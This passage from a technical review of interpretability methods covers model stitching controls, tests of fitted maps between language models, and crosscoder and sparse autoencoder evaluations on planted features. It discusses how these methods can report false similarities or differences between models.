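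When activations from direct matching gave high accuracy, the detectors also rated them as normal. Direct matching also did well on behavioural tests modelled on those of Ding and colleagues. Across ResNets and vision transformers on three image datasets, its stitched accuracy had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with the loss of probe accuracy after deleting components, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. On the test with different seeds and depths, the correlations were 0.89 to 0.98 for direct matching and 0.86 to 0.99 for CKA. The Procrustes distance, which Ding and colleagues had recommended, showed no significant correlation in one of these seed tests. The distance version of direct matching also failed one, so the good results apply to the version scored by accuracy.

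Balogh and Jelasity think that label-trained stitching can still provide evidence of a difference. If a joining layer cannot make two networks work together even when it is free to exploit the receiver, they probably lack what the task requires. This inference is reasonable only if training has found a good map, which is not guaranteed. In an experiment with VGG19 networks described below, changing only the joining layer's starting weights made accuracy vary between 40 and 80 percent.

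### Networks that rely on different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built pairs of networks that process different features, unlike layers at different depths of one network. They used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour per class, so that a network could classify the images by shape or by colour. They trained one ResNet-18 to use shape, on digits with random background colours, and another to use colour, on plain coloured squares.

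The shape network classified 97.8 percent of the test images correctly, all of which had matching colour and digit. Its accuracy rose to 99.9 percent when the colour network supplied the layers before the first residual block. The colour network got 68.6 percent by itself and 98.5 percent with the shape network's early layers. By the usual criterion, the two networks are compatible and each apparently has a better representation than the other. Stitching the shape network to itself also raised its accuracy, to 99.5 percent. A perfect alignment would have changed nothing, so the joining layer must have added something, probably by using the background colour.

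Early layers pass on information that a network does not use, so the colour network may have transmitted the digit's shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested the joining layer on plain coloured squares, with a receiver trained on greyscale digits. The stitched network got 100 percent on colours at every layer, compared with the receiver's normal accuracy of 99.0 percent on digits. There was no shape to transmit, so the joining layer had assigned each colour to a digit.

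The next experiment had no sender. Smith and colleagues generated a random vector for each class, added noise to make thousands of samples, and fed these to the joining layer as if they were activations. The receiver classified them as well as it classified real digits. Accuracy depended on how tight the clusters were. With a receiver that got 98 percent on digits, stitched accuracy was 99.7 percent at a noise level of 0.5 and 96.0 percent at a level of 1.0. The experimenter can therefore make the stitching penalty positive or negative by adjusting the noise.

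A further experiment applied the same idea to ResNet-50 networks and larger images. One network had been trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose photographs have altered textures. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet rely heavily on texture, but those trained on the stylized version have to rely on shape. Another network had learned to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms of their songs.

| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 4 | Before block 5 | Before classifier | Reference |
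|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) into birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Noise clusters into ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

Smith and colleagues count a pair as compatible if the stitched network's accuracy is at least as high as a reference accuracy. The reference is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except for the first pair, where it is the Stylized network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

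The birdsong result is weaker than it sounds because that pair exceeds the reference only just before the classifier, where the receiver makes no difference. The 88.4 percent shows only that a linear classifier can separate ten ImageNet classes using features from an ImageNet network, which is expected. The noise clusters are better evidence because they reach 96.6 percent with several of the receiver's blocks still to run. The second row shows that some pairs fail. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the Stylized network's lower accuracy, since poorly separated classes are harder to map.

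The simplest of their experiments uses only one network. They cut a digit classifier in two, put a joining layer in the gap, and trained that layer with every label moved up by one, so that an image of a 7 had to produce the answer 8. The correct alignment is the identity map, which would get almost every answer wrong. When the cut was at a later layer, the joining layer still reached about the network's normal accuracy on the moved labels. Restricting the joining layer to rotations and reflections might not prevent this, because the class centres in the last layers of a well-trained classifier are often about equally far apart, and a reflection can then exchange any two of them.

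Limiting the size of the joining layer's weights did not help either. With a light penalty on them, a colour sender stitched to a digit receiver reached at least 99.9 percent at all six layers. With a penalty ten times stronger, that pair did better at four of the six layers than the colour network stitched to itself. Any limit strict enough to reject the false match would therefore have rejected many true ones.

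### What the untrained sender would have caught

Smith and colleagues also tried untrained senders, which sometimes stitched successfully. On plain coloured squares, an untrained sender reached 100 percent at every layer, as did the trained colour network. This is unsurprising because random layers preserve colour. A linear classifier on an untrained ResNet-18 got 100 percent on the colours at every depth. On greyscale digits, it got 98 percent near the input and 83 percent just before the output.

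A researcher who ran Bansal and colleagues' control on the coloured squares would therefore have known that the high accuracy was uninformative. In the first experiment, with coloured digits, untrained senders gave higher accuracy than the receiver's own but slightly lower accuracy than trained senders, so the control would at least have shown how little of the result depended on training. Smith and colleagues think the untrained networks strengthen their argument, because these networks are another source of clusters that the joining layer can use. Both readings can be right, since the control is necessary on easy data, where results often fail it, but passing it on hard data does not show that two trained networks use the same cues.

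### Inputs that the sender cannot distinguish

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) proposes a fix that tests for shared cues by changing the inputs used to train the joining layer.

1. For each training image $x$, start from random noise and adjust the pixels for 200 steps, until the sender's activation for the new input $x'$ is almost the same as for $x$:

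$$\frac{\lVert r(x')-r(x)\rVert}{\lVert r(x)\rVert}\le\rho$$

where $\rho$ is a small tolerance.

2. Run $x'$ through the complete receiver and record its response.
3. Train the joining layer to make the stitched network respond to $x'$ in the same way.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images and compare its predictions with the receiver's.

The stitched network must respond almost identically to $x$ and $x'$, because the sender's activations for them are almost identical. If the receiver uses the same cues as the sender, it also responds similarly to both, and the joining layer learns the right map. If the sender instead classifies images by one coloured pixel, $x'$ only needs to reproduce that pixel and can otherwise be noise. A receiver that classifies by content then responds arbitrarily to $x'$, so the joining layer learns a map that fails on ordinary images.

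The targets in step 3 have to come from the receiver. Training on the correct labels would bring back the old problem, since the labels do not depend on how the receiver responds to $x'$. Athanasiadis and colleagues tried three kinds of target: the receiver's output probabilities, its activations at the join, as in direct matching, and its activations in all later layers up to the one before the classifier. For the final comparison, they used the agreement between the two lists of class probabilities $g$ and $h$,

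$$\frac{g^{\top}h}{\max(g^{\top}g,\;h^{\top}h)},$$

averaged over the test images.

They stitched four sender networks into one CIFAR-10 classifier: the classifier itself, a copy trained from another seed, a network trained mainly without labels, and a network that relied on a coloured pixel and performed barely above chance without it. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers for all four, whichever training target was used. With the new inputs, agreement for the pixel network soon fell to chance, and the other three ranked in the expected order.

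In a second control, neither network had seen the cue before. The sender had learned ten ImageNet classes and the receiver CIFAR-10, and the researchers added class-coded pixels only to the images used to train the joining layer. They then measured how much agreement dropped when they swapped the pixel codes between classes. Ordinary stitching relied on the pixels regardless of the training target, while the new method reduced this reliance, often to almost nothing.

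| Joining layer | Matches a layer to itself | Matches layers across seeds | Rejects a sender that uses another cue | Ignores a cue new to both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | Often fails | Mostly fails | No | No |
| Direct matching | Yes | Often on ResNet-18, rarely on ViT-Ti | Not in the deepest layers | No |
| New inputs, receiver's outputs as target | – | – | Yes | Partly |
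| New inputs, all later activations as target | – | – | Yes | Yes, except on ViT-Tiny |
| New inputs, direct matching | – | – | Yes | Yes |

The dashes are there because Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched only layers at the same depth. As a positive control, they tested whether the method recognises a network stitched to itself. It failed on ViT-Base, a larger vision transformer, when the target was the receiver's outputs. No single target was best for every architecture.

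The method may also overstate the difference between two networks. The artificial inputs look nothing like photographs, and two networks could use the same features of real images but respond differently to patterned noise. The second seed scored lower than the identical network, but without an independent measure of what two seeds share, it is hard to know how much of that drop reflects a real difference.

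This uncertainty affects the method's main new result. In 2023, Balogh and Jelasity used ordinary stitching and found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to cause errors) were functionally similar to normal networks. With the new inputs, the two kinds of network were much less similar, and two resistant networks resembled each other more than any other combination did. This undermines the earlier evidence of similarity, but the new ranking can't be confirmed because the true similarity of these pairs is unknown.

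### Transfers in both directions

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, instead requires the map to work both ways. An ordinary joining layer can draw on directions that have no effect on the sender's own behaviour, and it only has to produce a few activations that happen to work in the receiver. Grant's method learns an orthogonal matrix for each model, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, up to a scale factor. These are meant to line up the directions that matter for behaviour, so that the researcher can exchange those and leave the rest alone. For two models of equal width, the new activation in model 1 is

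$$h_1^{\text{new}}=Q_1^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_1h_1+D\,Q_2h_2\big]$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that selects the directions to exchange. The same matrices have to work for transfers from model 2 to model 1, from 1 to 2, and within each model. The score is how often a model then behaves as it should if the exchanged information had really been different. In a counting task, for example, a network that has seen three symbols but receives the state for five should go on to produce five.

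Using this method, Grant found that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task they learned. The method is stricter than ordinary stitching because it can leave most of an activation unchanged and its map cannot stretch or collapse directions. But the matrices are still trained on behaviour, so untrained models and shifted labels would be useful controls here too.

### Certifying a fitted map

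Some claims are about a particular map, such as the claim that a matrix $W$ translates the activations of a small language model into those of a larger one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) tests two ways of checking such claims. It fits $W$ by linear regression on half of a set of texts and evaluates it on the other half. Under one of the two checks, the descriptive criterion, the map passes if either linear CKA or $R^2$, the share of variance that the map explains, exceeds 0.5.

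The other check is an intervention. The experimenter adds a difference vector, derived from another text, to the smaller model's activation at one position in a text, and adds $W$ times that vector to the larger model's activation. If the map is right, the two models' predictions should shift similarly. A map passes if the median correlation between the shifts is above 0.2.

The study applied both checks to four pairings of layers from Pythia language models and three pairings from ESM-2, a family of protein models that predict hidden amino acids. For each pairing, it also tested five null maps, which should fail. The table gives medians.

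| Map | Pythia: $R^2$ | Pythia: CKA | Pythia: intervention | ESM-2: $R^2$ | ESM-2: CKA | ESM-2: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Fitted map, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 | −0.64 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Fitted to shuffled pairs | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Fitted to random data with the same covariance | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
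| Fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.01 | – | – | – |
| Fitted with amino acids shuffled within proteins | – | – | – | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Fitted to an untrained model | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The descriptive criterion accepted 12 of 20 null maps for Pythia and 12 of 15 for ESM-2. The intervention test rejected all of them and accepted the fitted map in all seven pairings.

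A random rotation makes $R^2$ negative because the predictions are as large as before but are now unrelated to the target. Their variance is therefore added to the error from the target variance they fail to explain. CKA stays the same because it compares the two models' activations and does not involve $W$. Computing CKA between the mapped activations and the target would not detect the rotation either, because CKA is invariant to rotations. The two models may well be as similar as 0.61 suggests, but that number does not support any particular map between them.

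This also makes the counts of 12 less informative than they look. CKA exceeded 0.5 in three of the four Pythia pairings and in all three ESM-2 pairings, so in each of these the criterion automatically accepted the four null maps that left the target model unchanged. The criterion had also rejected every null map in an earlier version of the experiment, and the researchers then replaced those maps with harder ones. The result of 12 of 20 therefore does not estimate how often people accept wrong maps in practice.

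Using $R^2$ alone would have avoided most of the errors. With a threshold of 0.5, only 2 of the 20 Pythia nulls and none of the ESM-2 nulls passed. But the same threshold would also have rejected the fitted map in at least two of the three ESM-2 pairings. $R^2$ must be measured on new data. On the data used for fitting, 80 percent of the Pythia nulls passed when there were only eight examples, and 20 percent still passed with 8,192.

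The intervention test avoids the main weakness of label-trained stitching, because $W$ is trained to match activations and is then evaluated by its effect on predictions. It is harder to establish whether the test accepts the right maps, because the fitted maps that the researchers call genuine have not been independently confirmed as such. The better positive controls are on ESM-2, where the test accepted both an identity map and a map between adjacent layers of one model in every case. The test also requires the two models to make the same kind of prediction. The researchers could not apply it to an English language model and a chemistry model, because the two have no shared vocabulary in which to compare the shifts.

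## Joint dictionaries tested on planted features

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a language model represents, so nobody can check directly whether a crosscoder sorts them correctly into shared and exclusive ones. Researchers therefore also train crosscoders on artificial activations built from concepts they chose.

### How a planted test works

1. Draw a random direction of length 1, $c_i$, for each concept.
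2. Mark each concept as shared, exclusive to model A or exclusive to model B.
3. For each data point, pick a few active concepts and give each a strength $s_i$.
4. Add up the active concepts that each model has, plus a little noise:

$$x^A=\sum_{i\in\text{shared}\,\cup\,\text{A only}}s_i\,c_i+\varepsilon^A,\qquad x^B=\sum_{i\in\text{shared}\,\cup\,\text{B only}}s_i\,T(c_i)+\varepsilon^B$$

Here $T$ is a random map that gives model B its own axes, as a different architecture would.

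5. Train the crosscoder on many such pairs, then compare its directions with the planted ones.

Suppose a shared concept $c_1$ is active with strength 0.8 and a concept $c_2$, exclusive to model A, is active with strength 0.5. Then model A's activation is $0.8c_1+0.5c_2$, and model B's is $0.8\,T(c_1)$.

A latent recovers a concept if their directions are close enough, for instance if their cosine similarity is above 0.8. Recall is the share of exclusive concepts that at least one latent recovers. The false-positive rate is the share of latents labelled exclusive that do not correspond to an exclusive concept.

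For example, suppose two models have 100 concepts between them, with 90 shared and five exclusive to each. A crosscoder labels 12 latents as exclusive. Seven of them recover seven different exclusive concepts, three recover shared concepts and two recover nothing. Recall is 7/10, or 70 percent, and the false-positive rate is 5/12, or 42 percent. In ordinary statistics, the false-positive rate would be the share of shared concepts with the wrong label, which is 3/90, or about 3 percent. The two figures differ so much because shared concepts far outnumber exclusive ones, so a small error rate among them produces many false findings of difference.

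### Three crosscoder designs compared

Jiralerspong and Bricken planted 2,048 concepts in 256 dimensions. Each of the two models has 51 concepts of its own, or 2.5 percent of the total, and they share the other 1,946. Concepts differ in frequency, and some tend to occur together. They trained on 800 million pairs of activations and averaged their results over five random seeds.

The random map stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the two models have different geometry, and the test is about the features they share. If activity were spread evenly over all 256 dimensions, linear CKA between the models would be only about 0.7 even if they shared every concept.

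All three designs use BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest latent activations in each batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. They differ in how a latent can become exclusive.

- In the standard crosscoder, every latent can have a direction in both models. After training, a latent counts as exclusive if one direction is more than four times as long as the other.
- The second design has designated shared features. A tenth of the latents must have the same direction in both models, and these may be active twice as often as usual. They are meant to absorb what the models have in common and leave the other latents free for differences.
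- The third design, by Jiralerspong and Bricken, has dedicated exclusive features. Before training, the researcher reserves some latents for model A and some for model B. A latent reserved for A cannot help to rebuild B's activations, so its direction in B is exactly zero.

The dedicated design recovered more exclusive concepts than any other design. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably usual with real models. The dedicated design also generally had a higher false-positive rate.

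Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, since an auditor can discard a false alarm but cannot examine a difference that the method missed. Its value depends on how easily the auditor can recognise false alarms. The researchers suggest that latents matching no concept might be easy to filter out in real models, because a written description of such a latent should predict its activity badly. That filter may not be reliable, since Heap and colleagues got accurate descriptions for latents of randomised transformers. It also would not help with mislabelled shared concepts, because these are real and should be easy to describe.

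The number of reserved latents also matters. If a researcher reserves 204 latents for 102 exclusive concepts, at least half of them must be duplicates or false positives, however well training goes. If the two models were identical, every active latent in the reserved groups would be a false positive. A standard crosscoder doesn't reserve latents for exclusive concepts, so it could in principle yield no differences.

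The comparison was probably unfair to the design with designated shared features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues proposed it in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* for comparing a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, where a concept usually has a similar direction in both. In the planted test, the random map makes a concept's two directions nearly perpendicular. A single direction halfway between them has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, below the 0.8 needed for recovery. The designated shared features, a tenth of that dictionary, therefore had little chance of recovering shared concepts in both models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also mention a version that ties only the lengths of the two directions, which would have avoided the problem.

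### Why exclusive concepts come late

In all three designs, the crosscoder learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken set how often each concept appeared without regard to whether it was shared, so rarity does not explain the delay.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already offered an explanation. Suppose that representing a concept reduces the reconstruction error in one model by $b$, and that the penalty for an active latent is $c$ per model. An exclusive latent then lowers the training loss by $b-c$ and a shared latent by $2(b-c)$. If there are enough latents for every concept, both kinds are worth learning, but if latents are scarce, training favours the shared ones. BatchTopK has no such penalty and instead limits how many latents can be active. This favours sharing even more, because a shared latent reduces the error by $2b$ and an exclusive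 one by $b$, yet each counts once towards the limit.

Having fewer latents per concept also changes what the exclusive latents contain. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often with 450 planted concepts and 4,096 latents, but that exclusive latents were active more often with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents. The researchers think that when latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to cover several unrelated concepts to be worth including, which would make it hard to interpret.

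Reserving latents shortened the delay in Jiralerspong and Bricken's test but did not remove it. A crosscoder trained too briefly is therefore likely to miss real differences, and so is one with a small dictionary.

### What one-model dictionaries recover

A crosscoder can sort concepts correctly only if sparse dictionaries can find them. Tests with a single model measure how well dictionaries find concepts, and the results depend heavily on the dictionary's design.

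Korznikov and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity, which is unknown for a real model. In one version of the data all concepts were equally common, and in the other their frequencies varied by a factor of up to about 20,000.

| Design | Concepts recovered, equal frequencies | Concepts recovered, varied frequencies |
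|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for every input, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents that must each rebuild the activations alone. With equal frequencies, the three designs that failed still explained about 67 percent of the variance. With varied frequencies, all four explained about 71 percent, and the concepts they recovered were almost all among the most common.

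A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing the right concepts, because 3,200 directions densely fill a 100-dimensional space. Even if the directions were random, a search that added the best one at each step could explain more than 80 percent of a typical activation's variance with only 20 of them. Explained variance is therefore weak evidence here that a dictionary has recovered the right concepts.

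TopK's success shows that the equal-frequency data contained enough information to find the concepts, so a lack of information does not explain the other designs' poorer results. This is a concern for crosscoder research because the crosscoders in Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison use BatchTopK. However, the planted concepts in their crosscoder test overlap less, which should make the task easier. For random directions, the typical cosine between a concept and its closest neighbour is about 0.22 in that test, compared with about 0.36 in the data of Korznikov and colleagues.

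Korznikov and colleagues also built negative controls for real language models by training autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values. In one control, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Across their controls, they report scores close to those of fully trained autoencoders. The controls scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well descriptions predict a latent's activity, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing specific facts. The 0.8 limit is fairly loose, since it leaves 36 percent of a direction's squared length free to change. Still, the results show that these scores don't prove that a dictionary found a model's own concepts.

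### A larger benchmark and a perfect dictionary

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions and added structure that simpler tests lack. About two thirds of the concepts belong to trees. A specific concept such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active, and only one concept with the same parent can be active at a time. Some concepts occur much more often than others, and some tend to occur together. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have too few to represent every concept in a model.

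They measure recovery by finding the one-to-one pairing of latents and concepts with the highest total similarity, then averaging the cosines of the pairs. They also check whether each latent is active at the same times as its concept. No design performed perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered concepts best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which pick latents one at a time, improved reconstruction by exploiting overlaps between concepts without learning the concepts themselves.

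Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used this data to check the measures used to evaluate autoencoders. Researchers usually use SAEBench, a set of indirect measures that need no known concepts. Chanin applied artificial versions of three of these measures to 35 trained autoencoders and to a perfect dictionary, whose 4,096 latents had exactly the right directions and activations. He also scored two autoencoders with random weights and one whose decoder directions he had shuffled among the latents.

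The shuffled control keeps every direction in the dictionary but assigns each one to the wrong latent. The average cosine does not change, because the pairing ignores the order of the latents, but the dictionary can no longer rebuild the activations. The recall measure in Jiralerspong and Bricken's test has the same limitation, because it also depends only on directions and not on when a latent is active.

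As another negative control, Chanin used concepts too rare for the dictionary to cover. A sound measure should correlate with true quality on covered concepts but not on uncovered ones. The table shows rank correlations with the average cosine.

| Measure | Covered concepts | Concepts not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 4 latents | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | 0.19 |
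| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.65 | – |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | −0.64 | – |

Sparse probing, which tests whether a concept can be detected from a few latents, did reasonably well. But with 16 latents its accuracy was above 99 percent for almost every autoencoder, which left little room to rank them. The other two measures are based on how deleting latents affects simple classifiers. Targeted probe perturbation followed quality more closely on concepts the dictionary did not cover. Spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even though it looks acceptable with 10 latents. The perfect dictionary was an essential positive control, because a correlation over imperfect dictionaries could not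 have revealed this error.

### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

A test with planted features has one right answer. On real activations, two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model can learn different features, which limits what we can conclude from comparing dictionaries from two models.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one, once by the directions that activate them (the encoder) and once by the directions they write (the decoder). A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42 percent of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M and 30 percent of 131,072 for Llama 3 8B. Chance would produce almost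 no matches at that threshold in so many dimensions, so the dictionaries have something in common. But most latents had no counterpart, and many of those were easy to interpret.

Agreement rose with longer training and fell with more latents. It was higher for autoencoders with an older type of sparsity penalty. Earlier studies of small dictionaries of that type had found more than 90 percent agreement on GPT-2.

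Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. The average was about 75 percent, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Their rule for counting a latent as having reappeared was more lenient, since it used only decoder directions, and their dictionaries had only 16,384 latents. Removing the unstable latents damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

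They argue that unstable latents are often different descriptions of the same part of the space. Suppose one dictionary uses three perpendicular directions, and another covers the same three dimensions with (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the other, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found this in planted data with concepts confined to a low-dimensional region, where the autoencoders recovered the region but not the individual concepts.

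In GPT-2, the unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the space. A random subspace of that size captures about 60 percent of any direction's squared length, so only overlap above this chance level counts as evidence. Better evidence comes from a classifier that learned to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run and did nearly as well on another run.

The amount of data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule on Gemma-2-2B to compare autoencoders trained on part of the data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens.

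| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner in both pairings | BatchTopK: shared latents | ReLU: shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction came close to the reference long before the latents did. An autoencoder can therefore look fully trained by the usual measures even though more data would still change most of its latents.

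These figures probably overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latents have the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. If they started from the same weights, some of the agreement, especially on partners, may come from the shared initialisation.

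Balagansky and colleagues matched latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, using Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every autoencoder in that collection was initialized with the same random seed, and they think the matches probably depend on this. A simple negative control would be to train two autoencoders from one seed on unrelated activations and count the matches.

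### Claims of universal features

Some researchers train a dictionary on each of two language models, match the latents, and conclude that the models have universal features. The match rate between the models should be compared with the rate between two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds. If the same-model rate is 30 percent, then a rate of 25 percent between two models could mean that the models are nearly identical in this respect. An unmatched latent is not evidence of a difference, since about 70 percent of latents would have no match even if both dictionaries were trained on the same model.

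Directions from two different models lie in different spaces, so researchers have to match latents another way, for example by how strongly their activations correlate on the same text. Random pairs are too easy a baseline to beat if the real pairs are the best of many candidates. If a latent has no counterpart among 16,000 latents in the other model, its correlations with them over 1,000 tokens will average 0, but the highest will be about 0.13 by chance, and possibly much higher if the latents are rarely active. A fair control shuffles the text and repeats the whole search for matches, for the same reason that Gröger and colleagues repeat the search over layers.

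Random pairing is more useful if the researcher matches latents by their activations and then tests something else, such as whether the angles between the matched latents' directions are similar in both models. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues as finding that the spaces spanned by such features are similar even across language models. These spaces can be similar even when agreement between individual latents is low, as the example with three directions shows.

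*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) avoids matching by using a single dictionary of 32,768 latents for several language models. Adapters first map each model's activations into a common space. On the same text, two models' sets of 32 active latents have an overlap of 0.59 to 0.61 (the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either), so about 24 of the 32 are the same. Two random sets would share almost none, but some latents are active much more often than others, so the overlap on different texts would be a better baseline.

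The overlap was just as high for OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary. This shows that the latents carry over to a new model once it has an adapter. It is weaker evidence that the models developed the same features independently, because the adapters map the models' activations into a shared space before they reach the dictionary. Repeating the test on untrained models, each with its own adapter, would show how much of the overlap comes from the text and the adapters.

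### How closely planted data resembles a real model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. The benchmark builds each planted activation as a sum of a few concept directions, which is the form sparse autoencoders assume. A design that fails the benchmark is unlikely to work on a real model, but passing does not guarantee that it will work on activations without this form.

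The benchmark's designers tried to make its data realistic in measurable ways. The activations have about the same average length as those in one layer of Pythia 160M, and the typical overlap between neighbouring concepts is 0.15, which the designers estimate a billion concepts would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. By that standard, the concepts in Korznikov and colleagues' data, with an overlap of 0.36, are very crowded, so some of the failures found there may not carry over to language models. The benchmark also reproduces several known results from language models, including that Matryoshka autoencoders learn good latents but reconstruct activations poorly.

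Conclusions can still change with details of the planted data. When Chanin varied the artificial model within reasonable limits, the correlation between spurious correlation removal scores and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. A ranking of crosscoder designs could be just as sensitive, and Jiralerspong and Bricken's data has no hierarchy of concepts.

In their data, a shared concept is also always active in both models at once, with exactly the same strength. Real models may both have a concept but use it in slightly different contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues imitated this by drawing concepts from a common pool and varying how often each was active in both models at once. Their crosscoder represented concepts that were rarely active in both as exclusive to one model, in similar numbers for each.

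This might explain why the crosscoder found almost equal numbers of exclusive latents on both sides in their comparisons of real models. Their simpler planted data could not reproduce that result, because the numbers there followed the planted proportions. Whether the labels in the modified test are wrong depends on the meaning of "shared". Both models have the concept, so the crosscoder was wrong to call it exclusive if "shared" means that both models can represent it, but right if the two features must also be active on the same inputs.

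## Crosscoders on real pairs of models

When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on a language model and its fine-tuned version, the latents seemed to form three clear groups. Most had directions of similar length in both models, some had a direction of near-zero length in the base model, and the rest had one in the fine-tuned model. A near-zero length in the base model suggested that fine-tuning had introduced the concept. Minder and colleagues then showed that the training loss can produce the same pattern for concepts that both models have. This is the best-documented case of a false difference in crosscoder research.

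### How a shared concept comes to look exclusive

The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty to keep its latents sparse. Each active latent adds

$$\mu\,f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

to the training loss, where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose both models represent apologies along the same direction, with a strength of 2 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model. Let $\mu$ be 1, and let the reconstruction loss be half the squared error in each model. Reproducing a strength $s$ as $c$ gives a total loss of $\frac12(s-c)^2+c$, which is lowest at $c=s-1$, or at 0 if $s$ is below 1. The crosscoder therefore reproduces the chat model's 2 as 1 and the base model's 0.8 as 0. Reproducing 0.8 exactly would give a loss of 0.8, while ignoring it gives 0.32. The latent loses its base direction and counts as chat-only, although the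 base model represents apologies at 40 percent of the chat model's strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The crosscoder's penalty encourages shrinkage because it applies to the two lengths separately. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on both activation vectors joined end to end would penalise their joint length, $\sqrt{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}$. If the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0.1, the pressure to shorten the base direction is about ten times as strong under the crosscoder's penalty as under the joint one.

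The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even if the concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose its strength is always 2, and that it is active in both models on 80 inputs, only in the chat model on 10 and only in the base model on another 10. An accurate dictionary would use three latents, one for each case, with a penalty of $2\times(80\times2+10+10)=360$. But a chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each active on 90 inputs, would reconstruct the activations equally well with the same penalty, $2\times(90+90)=360$. This solution uses one fewer latent, so the crosscoder may well learn it. The chat-only latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the concept is also active in the base model on 80 of the latent's 90 inputs.

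BatchTopK limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their lengths, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. Decoupling also uses more of the allowed activations. In this example, the two latents are active 180 times in total, while the three latents are active 100 times. Training with BatchTopK should therefore produce the accurate three-latent version if the dictionary has enough latents.

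### Latent scaling

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model's activations. Their method, latent scaling, keeps the latent's activations and its chat direction, and finds the multiple that best fits the base model:

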